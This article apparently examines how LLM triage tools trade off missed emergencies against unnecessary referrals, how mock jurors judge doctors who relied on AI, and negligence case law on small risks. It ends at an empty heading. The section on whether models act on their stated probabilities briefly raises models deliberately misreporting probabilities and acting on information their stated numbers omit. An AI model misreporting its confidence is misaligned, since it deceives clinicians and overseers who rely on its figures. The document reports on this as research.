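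Allowing a conversation can make results better or worse. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who said that when a rerun allowed follow-up questions, the model asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Asking a question is safer than advising the patient to wait two days, but it helps only if the patient answers well and the model then gives the right advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models working alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than a control group.

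Newer models still under-triage some serious cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

### Inferring a cost ratio from decisions

Advice to wait can come from a low probability of an emergency or from a high threshold for acting on one. A test that scores only the advice can't distinguish between them. Yamin and colleagues used Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes to separate the two, in four steps:

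1. They gave a model a vignette and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same vignette and asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. After doing this for every vignette, they fitted a curve to find the probability at which the model's answers switched from no to yes.
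4. They converted that switching point into a cost ratio by running the action-threshold formula backwards.

If the switching point is *t*, the formula gives:

cost ratio = (1 − *t*) / *t*

Suppose a model advises patients to stay at home when it estimates a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an emergency, and to go to hospital when it estimates 25% or 40%. It switches at around 20%, so it behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Real decisions don't switch as cleanly, so the researchers fitted a curve to find each model's threshold. Applying that single threshold to the model's own probabilities generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

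The study tested six models at three levels of reasoning each. On the main set of 576 cases, the highlighted models had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, so they ranked emergencies above other cases very well. But the 64 emergencies in this set are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases that ChatGPT Health had struggled with, so the AUROCs only show how well the models rank those two illnesses above the non-emergency vignettes. On a larger set of 1,248 cases, which added textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies, AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.94.

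Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Calibration here means agreement with the doctors' labels, because the patients are fictional and have no outcomes. It also depends on which cases count as emergencies. Emergencies make up 11% of the smaller set and 51% of the larger one.

ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies in the main set and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Without instructions about priorities, three of the newer models caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28% unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the trade-off each system makes, because even GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well.

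The default cost ratios varied widely, from moderately to strongly weighted towards safety, and changed with the level of reasoning. A ratio inferred from stated probabilities can make the advice look more cautious than it is. If a model starts recommending emergency care at a stated probability of 10%, its inferred ratio is 9. But if half of the patients it places at 10% need emergency care, it is advising people to stay at home until their actual risk reaches 50%, which is a ratio of 1.

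### Telling a model which errors matter more

Yamin and colleagues then stated in the prompt how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary trip. They used seven ratios, ranging from 100 times less serious to 100 times more serious. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the share rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

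Among the other models, GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely when they used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to it. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

These results don't extend to thresholds as low as the one in the chest-pain case. The most cautious ratio in the study, 100 to 1, corresponds to a threshold of about 1%. A threshold of 0.17% corresponds to a ratio of nearly 600 to 1, and a model that followed the milder instruction might not follow that one.

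The researchers also caution that a high threshold doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors, because it caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT Health may not have followed any consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the product exactly, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer publicly available and OpenAI has not disclosed its hidden instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. They therefore can't establish how much of the original 52% a better prompt would have prevented.

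### Advice to wait as an excuse

Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% probability of needing emergency care. Four of the ratios that Yamin and colleagues tested would lead to the following advice:

| How bad a missed emergency is, compared with an unnecessary trip | Threshold | Advice at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | Wait |
| 5 times as bad | 17% | Wait |
| 10 times as bad | 9% | Go now |
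| 100 times as bad | 1% | Go now |

The facts about the patient and the probability are the same in every row. Only the value placed on a missed emergency changes, and this change reverses the advice. A clinician who says "the model advised waiting" is therefore relying on a value judgment as well as a medical one.

Perhaps nobody chose that value judgment. The developer may never have set a cost ratio, the hospital may not know that the tool has one, and changing the reasoning setting can alter it. Or someone may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the patient, for instance by adding hidden instructions that favor an insurer. In either case, the clinician can't defend the trade-off without knowing what it was.

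A probability compared with a declared threshold is a better justification for not acting than a bare recommendation to wait, because other people can check both numbers. If a clinic refers patients above 9% and the model gave this patient 4%, an expert can examine whether patients given 4% really have a risk close to that, and whether 9% was a reasonable threshold. If the clinic kept only the word "wait", neither check is possible from its records. Someone could try to infer the threshold later by running many cases through the tool, but only if the same version is still available, and the tested version of ChatGPT Health is not.

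Advice alone can be good evidence if someone has measured its results. A hospital could follow thousands of patients who received a tool's advice to wait, count how many needed emergency care, and decide whether that error rate was acceptable. It would then have made the value judgment itself, even without knowing the tool's internal threshold. But it would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model.

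A model's stated cost ratio does not reliably predict its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four language models choose between diagnosing a condition, ruling it out and deferring the decision. The ratios that the models stated for each task predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, compared with a third for random guessing. Ratios inferred from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%.

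### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A declared threshold is useful only if the probability compared with it reflects what the model has inferred about the patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model's stated probability contained everything it had inferred about whether a patient was ill, also knowing its decision shouldn't help anyone predict the illness. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 10% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the first group turns out to have the condition more often, the decisions contained information that the stated probability left out.

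The researchers applied the test to four models and four diagnostic tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children). The decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations, though usually only a small amount for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The average reduction across models was largest for heart disease, at 16%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the discrepancy.

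In most combinations, the models became more likely to diagnose an illness as their stated probability rose. Even a model that passes such tests could be deliberately misreporting its probabilities.

Other studies have found larger gaps between models' probabilities and their actions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often describe their uncertainty accurately but didn't use it to avoid losses, even with severe penalties for errors. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats stated probabilities as a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, but warns that the model may not act as its stated probability and the threshold in the prompt would imply. The triage results are more encouraging, but because findings differ between studies, a hospital would need to test its own model on its own task.

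The order in which information arrives can also change a model's decision without changing the probabilities behind it much. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 diagnostic cases, one fact at a time. After each fact, the model could wait for more or commit to a diagnosis. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each candidate diagnosis from its output probabilities, without asking it to state a number.

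Reordering the early facts changed the diagnosis, or whether the model reached one, in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. Yet when both versions of a case reached the point where the evidence was sufficient, the model's probabilities were similar in both. Many of the errors came from committing to a diagnosis too early, as in CARE-Bench, where models seldom asked for missing information. When a model had committed too early, making it wait until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points.

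Giving a model the probability can change its priorities. In the revealed-preferences study, adding a probability to the prompt made the models less willing to defer, which changed their inferred cost ratios. A hospital that gave a chatbot a risk score and asked what to do could therefore change the chatbot's trade-off unintentionally.

The hospital can avoid this by having ordinary software compare the probability with the hospital's declared threshold, so that the model never makes the decision. The threshold is then known and stays the same for every patient, although the probability still needs checking against outcomes. A separate recommendation from the model would also be useful. If the model gives a low probability but recommends emergency care, the recommendation may reflect information that the number omits, and a clinician who cites the number alone has a weaker excuse for doing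 nothing.

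## How mock jurors judge a miss that an AI shared

A doctor who cites a low AI estimate in an American court may have to persuade a jury that relying on it was reasonable. Few negligence cases about medical AI have reached a jury, so researchers run *mock-jury experiments*. They describe a lawsuit to members of the public, change one detail for a randomly chosen group, and compare the verdicts. The results show which facts sway people, but not whether those facts should sway them.

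### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main experiment on misses that an AI shared in NEJM AI in 2025. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), they recruited 1,334 US adults eligible for jury duty. Each participant read about a patient or family suing a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. They then answered a single question about whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient or family.

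AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 participants read about a brain bleed and 682 about lung cancer. Each case had five versions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In two, an AI also found nothing, and one of these gave the AI's false omission rate as 1%. In the other two, the AI found the abnormality, and one of these gave its false discovery rate as 50%, meaning that half of its alarms were false.

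| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Telling participants only that the AI had made the same mistake helped the radiologist little. The difference from the version without AI was 6.3 percentage points for the brain bleed (*p* = 0.33) and 1.7 points for the cancer (*p* = 0.77), and either could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. With about 130 people in each group, the brain-bleed result is compatible with anything from an 18-point advantage for the radiologist to a 6-point disadvantage.

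In the brain-bleed case, the 1% figure cut the share siding with the plaintiff from 50.0% to 34.0%, which is 22 points below the share in the version without AI. In the cancer case the share fell by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity. However, drops of 16 and 7 points are not clearly different in groups of this size, so the difference may be due to chance. The figure probably helps radiologists on average, but how much it helps in a given case is uncertain.

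Mock jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, in both the brain bleed and cancer cases. Telling them that half of the AI's alarms were false removed this effect in the brain bleed case but left most of it in the cancer case.

### What jurors may take 1% to mean

A false omission rate of 1% means that 1% of the scans a tool marks as clear actually show a brain bleed, but a juror could easily take it to mean that the tool misses 1% of bleeds. A tool with both of the error rates in the experiment would miss 8% of bleeds if 10% of scans showed one, 18% if 5% did, and 49% if 2% did.

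Brown University's summary of the research, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, misdefines the rate as "the proportion of AI results that AI incorrectly flagged as negative", which divides the errors by all results instead of only the negative ones. The two figures are close when a tool marks nearly every scan negative, but in the British trial of chest X-rays they differed fivefold.

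A yes-or-no verdict can't show how participants understood the error rate. They may have reasoned that if even a very reliable tool missed this bleed, a careful radiologist could miss it too. If so, a rate of 1% should help the radiologist more than 10%.

Alternatively, any mention of errors may have reminded jurors that mistakes happen. The researchers favour this explanation, partly because disclosing an error rate helped the radiologist whether the rate was 1% or 50%. Bernstein says that people often think of AI as magic and are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes errors. If so, a rate of 10% might have helped the radiologist just as much, and the verdicts would be weak evidence of whether jurors find a low rate persuasive.

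A false discovery rate of 50% gives a radiologist reason to doubt the AI when it flags a bleed, while a false omission rate of 1% gives reason to trust it when it flags nothing. Both disclosures could therefore have helped the radiologist because participants understood them. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving different groups false omission rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, and by telling some participants the share of bleeds that the tool misses. Bernstein and colleagues used only one value of each rate.

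A related result suggests that skill with numbers may not matter much. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, told participants that a diagnostic aid was more accurate than the doctor, and those who were better with numbers did not respond differently from the others. But a general statement that an aid is more accurate is much easier to understand than a false omission rate.

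### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke and needs a CT scan to rule out a bleed before getting t-PA, a drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

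The researchers varied only how the radiologist worked, and the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked once without the AI's result and again with it. Of the 142 people who read about the single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about the double reading.

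The share for the double reading is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was used, which suggests that an independent first look can cancel the penalty for contradicting AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't examine why. Participants may have rewarded the extra effort, or they may have wanted evidence that the radiologist had formed their own opinion.

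AJMC points out that this study doesn't show whether a double reading also helps when the AI misses the bleed. There is good reason to expect that it would, because a doctor who has already seen a low estimate may agree with it only because it influenced them. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they recorded their own view beforehand. In the chest-pain case, the doctor read the estimate before deciding against the blood test, so there is no record of an independent view.

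### When the AI recommends departing from standard care

The doctor in the chest-pain case also departed from customary practice by leaving out the troponin test. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how people judge a departure that an AI had recommended. Their March 2020 experiment concerned a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times as much. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the chosen dose harmed her.

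Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis covered 1,356 people after the researchers removed 693 who failed comprehension checks and 11 others.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They published the results in September 2026 but surveyed the public in 2023 and the doctors in 2023 and 2024.

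| Average rating (7 is most reasonable) | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | High dose, as the AI advised | High dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

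(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

The first two columns describe the same dose and harm and differ only in the AI's recommendation, as do the last two. In 2020, having an AI recommendation for the dose given raised the American ratings by 1.22 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised them by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended the dose given. American participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to standard care.

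In 2023 the pattern was the same, but the effects were much smaller. The AI's support made a difference of 0.42 points, about two-thirds less than in 2020, and standard care made a difference of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original findings have held up over time, which is true of the direction of the effects but not their size. Public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from the samples and the slightly different wording of the question. Either way, the 2020 figures are a poor guide to how much protection an AI's advice gives now, and even the newer ones are about three years old.

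The column for the high dose that the AI had advised is the most relevant to a doctor who skipped a customary test. American participants rated this decision above the middle of the scale in both years, and in 2023 they rated it about the same as giving the standard dose against the AI's advice. They did not regard following unusual advice as careless in itself. But they still rated the doctor highest when the AI's advice matched standard care, and the two conflict when a low estimate leads a doctor to omit a routine blood test.

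These ratings probably overstate how well the excuse works. Participants learned that the hospital routinely used the AI and, in the 2020 experiment, that it had all the relevant regulatory approvals. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who had typed the patient's symptoms into a chatbot. The experiments also had no version without AI, so, as Tobia and colleagues note, they can't show whether following an AI is safer for the doctor than never having consulted one.

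The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts usually rely on independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive. These doctors rated following the AI's advice as equally reasonable for either dose, and were more lenient than laypeople overall. German laypeople gave the doctor they were judging almost no credit for the AI's support when the dose was unusual (4.80 compared with 4.73). Medical experts might therefore accept an excuse based on an AI's advice more readily than members of the public would. However, the doctors who gave ratings came from only four academic hospitals and may have had less forensic experience than court-appointed experts.

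### Experiments with older decision aids

Psychologists studied similar questions with simpler decision aids long before radiologists had AI. For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a film of a malpractice trial to a national sample of adults eligible for jury duty. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate for possible appendicitis. An earlier conference report on the experiment, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), gives more detail. The aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for a patient's symptoms and signs. The trial had eight versions, all with the same harm to the patient. In some, the patient's symptoms would have scored 4 points, too few for a diagnosis of appendicitis, and in the others 7, which made it probable. Usable answers came back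 from 655 people.

Mock jurors were more likely to side with the doctor who operated on a patient with many symptoms, or who held back when the patient had few. Whether the doctor had used the score made no difference to the verdict. A doctor who didn't operate was therefore safer if the patient had few symptoms, but a low score gave no extra protection.

Of the 655 participants, 249 found that the doctor had failed to meet the standard of care, and they wanted harsher punishment if the doctor had used the score and defied it. The conference report also said that more participants found against a doctor who ignored a high score, but the journal article reports that the aid had no effect on verdicts. The journal article deserves more weight because it is the later and fuller analysis.

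Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, found more protection from blame for doctors who followed a computer aid. They gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a doctor's diagnosis led to a bad outcome. Participants found the doctor less at fault for agreeing with the aid, or for following it despite holding a different opinion, than for deciding without one. They judged a doctor who had defied the aid about as much at fault as one who had no aid. The medical students judged less harshly than the undergraduates, but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers.

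Bernstein and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their experiment, doctors who contradicted the AI got worse verdicts than doctors who had no AI, while those who agreed with it got no clear benefit until participants learned its error rate. People may expect more of computers than they did in 2006, and so now see ignoring one as reckless. But the experiments also differ in who took part, what the doctor did and what the question was, so comparing them can't show whether changed expectations explain the results. In both experiments, a doctor who made the same mistake as the computer fared better than one who overruled a computer that was right.

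In their 2021 experiments, Pezzo and colleagues added a case in which the doctor had an aid but didn't consult it. Participants did not rate this doctor significantly less competent than one whose story mentioned no aid. Ratings were higher if the doctor didn't use the aid because they expected to know the answer already, and lower if the reason was distrust. Participants also gave low ratings to a doctor who consulted the aid and then ignored it. Jurors may therefore expect a doctor to account for a model's output once it is on the record.

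*Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) found that students playing the part of patients thought less of doctors who used such an aid. In the filmed trial, however, using the score did not make an adverse verdict more likely.

### Judging a low risk after the harm

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after learning what happened, that it was more predictable than it was. This is a particular problem for a defence based on a low estimate, because the defence depends on how unlikely the harm seemed beforehand.

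In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people to judge a city's decision about whether to pay for a flood precaution. About three-quarters of those who judged it in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent to go without it.

*Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a study of lawsuits against auditors, distinguishes hindsight bias from the broader *outcome effect*, in which people think less of a decision because it turned out badly. Hindsight bias can cause an outcome effect, since a harm that now seems likely makes the person who ignored it look careless. Knowing the outcome can also change the standard that jurors apply, because professional standards leave room for interpretation. A juror who knows the patient had a heart attack could accept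 that its probability was only 0.5% and still decide that a careful doctor would order a test at that probability. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, describe outcome effects in lawsuits against auditors as robust.

The severity of the harm can also affect how jurors judge fault. Jurors are supposed to consider severity when they set damages, not when they decide fault, but Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, cites an experiment in which mock jurors used it for both. This could explain why more participants sided with the plaintiff in Bernstein's cancer case, in which the patient died, than in the brain-bleed case. But the two cases also differed in other ways, and without AI the gap was only 9 points, which could be chance.

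Hindsight especially affects how people judge images. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. If an AI missed the same abnormality, that helps the defence because it suggests the abnormality was harder to see than it now looks.

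An estimate recorded before the harm could reduce hindsight bias in a similar way, because it gives jurors evidence of how the risk looked at the time, which they otherwise have to imagine. That may be partly why the 1% figure helped in the brain-bleed case. But hindsight may instead lead a juror to conclude that the model was obviously wrong. In all the AI experiments described here, the patient came to harm, so they can't show how much of the blame came from the outcome.

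Explaining why a risk was low enough to accept may also backfire. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more when it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Using a higher value for each life did not protect the company. A hospital that set its testing threshold by weighing missed heart attacks against the price of blood tests could face the same reaction.

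Viscusi's participants decided how much to punish a company, whereas Bernstein's decided whether an individual doctor had met a duty of care. Jurors might accept a doctor's use of a threshold set by hospital policy and still resent the hospital for setting it. Participants in the AI experiments were told about error rates but not about thresholds or cost ratios, so the results don't show whether jurors would make this distinction.

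### When the doctor skips a test

The AI experiments concern reading images and choosing a drug dose, not skipping a test because of a low score. The closest evidence on that decision comes from two experiments about appendicitis. In the filmed trial, some doctors held back from surgery on a patient with a low score. The other experiment concerned a test but did not involve a score.

That second experiment appears in *The Effect of Shared Decisionmaking on Patients' Likelihood of Filing a Complaint* (Schoenfeld, Mader and colleagues, 2019). Participants read about a doctor and patient deciding whether to do a CT scan. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the conversation included no, brief or thorough shared decision-making. In all three versions the patient had no scan, and participants then learned that the patient had appendicitis.

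Participants who read either version with shared decision-making, even the one with a brief conversation, trusted the doctor more and were less likely to blame the doctor for the miss. HealthLeaders reports that there were 800 participants and that those who read about shared decision-making were 80% less likely to want a lawyer.

*Patients' involvement in decision making linked to lower malpractice risks* describes a much larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. Barry and colleagues gave each of 6,756 people one of 30 versions of a conversation about PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer. The versions varied in how far the patient took part in the decision, whether he had the test and what happened to him. People were more inclined to complain when the doctor had excluded the patient from the decision.

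Patients decide whether to complain or sue, and jurors judge only the cases that reach them, but *A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018) found a similar benefit among potential jurors. They heard a claim against an obstetrician after a woman had attempted labour following an earlier caesarean. The obstetrician had some protection when an aid had helped the woman choose between labour and another caesarean.

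The patient in the chest-pain case had no part in the decision to skip the blood test, and disclosing a false omission rate in court can't change that.

Bernstein's results may not carry over to a skipped test for another reason. The radiologists in that experiment had looked at the scans, and the AI's failure to see the bleed suggested that it was hard to see. A model's estimate of 0.5% doesn't suggest that a heart attack was hard to detect, because it doesn't indicate what the blood test would have found. A juror could accept that the model made an understandable mistake and still ask why the doctor hadn't ordered a cheap test that would probably have revealed the heart attack.

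Participants in these experiments usually read a short description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and competing experts. The filmed trial came closer, but its viewers still judged the case individually. Xi and Shroff name the lack of detail as the main limitation of Bernstein's study. A plaintiff's expert could point out that a tool with a 1% false omission rate may miss half of all bleeds, and nobody has shown that the 16-point benefit would remain after such testimony.

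Deliberation could make such effects larger. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like Bernstein's participants. In the brain-bleed case without AI, 56% of juries would start with at least seven members siding with the plaintiff. If the AI had also missed the bleed and the jurors knew about the 1% rate, only 7% of juries would. If the initial majority usually wins the others over, a 22-point difference in how many individuals side with the plaintiff could decide most trials. But discussion could also expose a misunderstanding about the 1%, which would shrink the defendant's advantage.

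Most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues argue that evidence about jurors still matters for these claims, because each side decides what to offer or accept partly by predicting what a jury would do.

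## Low estimates as a defence in court

A judge decides whether the law recognises a defence before jurors weigh it, and in many countries judges decide the whole case. A defendant can use a low estimate to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that other professionals would have done the same, or that someone else was responsible, such as the company that made the model. Judgments about AI estimates are still rare, so most of the law comes from older cases about small risks.

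### Foreseeable but unlikely

A doctor who cites an AI estimate of a 0.5% risk of heart attack can hardly also argue that the heart attack was unforeseeable, because the estimate is a forecast of that event. The estimate can only support the narrower claim that the risk was too small to require a precaution.

English judges accepted a low probability of harm as a defence in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman on the road outside. Balls had been hit onto the road only about six times in 30 years. The club knew that it could happen again, but the House of Lords held that the chance of injuring someone was small enough to ignore. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies the case to diagnostic software. If a system brings substantial benefits and its users have taken reasonable safeguards, a court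 may decide that a small risk of error did not require them to stop using it.

A later case makes this defence harder to use when the precaution is cheap. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), a ship's crew let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The Privy Council thought a fire unlikely, but held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing. A troponin test costs little, so the doctor in the chest-pain case would need a better reason for skipping it than the estimate alone.

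The defence is stronger when the type of error was unknown at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), an anaesthetic paralysed two patients after disinfectant seeped into it through invisible cracks in the glass containers. The hospital was not liable, because nobody then knew this could happen. A hospital that is among the first to use a model might make the same argument about a group of patients for whom the model unexpectedly fails.

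That argument gets weaker as evidence about the model accumulates. Berz points out that a claimant could use data from many patients to show that the same type of error keeps happening, without having to explain exactly how the model went wrong. Since the 2021 validation study of Epic's first sepsis model, for example, a hospital using that version would struggle to call a missed case of sepsis a surprise. A doctor there might never have heard of the study, so the defence could work for the doctor even if it failed for the hospital.

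### Professional custom

The second defence is that a competent colleague would also have done nothing. In England it rests on *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which held that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the practice must have a logical basis. As Berz explains, experts who defend a practice must therefore have weighed its risks against its benefits.

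In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a low probability failed as a defence. A man fell down the stairs and lost consciousness. A hospital discharged him the next day, but he remained unwell, and his general practitioner visited about a week later without sending him back. He had a bleed inside his skull. An expert defended the general practitioner's decision to leave him at home. The trial judge accepted that the risk of such a bleed was very small, but found the decision indefensible because the consequences could be disastrous and the hospital could have checked, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

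*Helling v. Carey* (1974) went further. Barbara Helling had seen two ophthalmologists in Washington State for years about her contact lenses and irritated eyes. The doctors first measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968, when she was 32, and found that she had glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 this way, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had glaucoma.

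The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the loss of sight was permanent. The court held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, whatever their profession's custom, and sent the case back only to determine damages. It relied partly on an earlier opinion in which Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

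The decision is hard to justify with the Hand formula. The court compared the price of one test with the loss of one woman's sight, but a rule that requires the test applies to everyone under 40. Suppose that each test costs $5, that 5% of healthy people get a false alarm, and that each false alarm costs another $100:

| | For 25,000 patients under 40 |
|---|---|
| Expected cases of glaucoma | 1 |
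| Cost of testing | $125,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,250 |
| Cost of false alarms | about $125,000 |
| Total cost of finding one case | about $250,000 |

On these illustrative figures, the test is worthwhile only if finding the case early prevents more than $250,000 of harm. Blindness at 32 may do more harm than that, but the court did not do the calculation. It also did not need to treat Helling as an average person under 40, because she had gone to the doctors repeatedly with eye complaints and her risk may have been higher than one in 25,000.

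Later law limited the decision without quite overturning it. In *Meeks v. Marx* (1976), a Washington appeals court confined it to ophthalmologists who fail to test for glaucoma in similar circumstances. In 1975, the state legislature had passed a statute requiring patients to prove that a doctor lacked the skill, care and learning possessed by others in the profession. Doctors hoped this would restore custom as the standard. But in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's Supreme Court noted that legislators had changed "practiced" to "possessed" in the bill, and held that doctors could still be negligent even if they did what their colleagues did.

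In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the court took a middle position under another statute, passed in 1976. Washington doctors must show the care of a reasonably prudent practitioner, and custom is evidence of that care but is not conclusive. Patients generally need an expert witness to say what a prudent doctor would have done. A Washington court today is therefore unlikely to require a test on its own authority, as the court did in *Helling*, but an expert can still persuade a jury that skipping the test was careless even though it was customary. The American Law Institute took a similar position in its 2024 revision.

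The doctor in the chest-pain case is in a weaker position than Helling's doctors. The patient's 0.5% risk was 125 times Helling's one in 25,000, and the custom was to test. The doctor would have to argue that relying on the model had become accepted practice.

Berz considers when that argument could succeed in England. In her example, a tool for detecting brain tumours early misses one, and the doctor investigates no further. If a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, had recommended the tool, relying on it would at first sight be reasonable. The defence would be weaker if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for similar patients, or if its result conflicted with other evidence. Berz argues that when a mistake could be fatal and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its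 result, the doctor may have to check the result by conventional means.

Regulatory approval alone gives less protection, because it allows a hospital to use a tool but doesn't show that doctors should trust it over other evidence. These are Berz's proposals for applying existing law, and English courts have not yet tested them.

Custom also gives English doctors less protection when they are accused of failing to mention a risk. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), they must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz cites *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon should have disclosed a 1–2% risk of paralysis. Doctors must also mention reasonable alternatives, but under *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. A doctor therefore need not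 offer a blood test that responsible doctors would regard as pointless for that patient, but must mention one they would regard as a reasonable option, even if the AI's estimate is low.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

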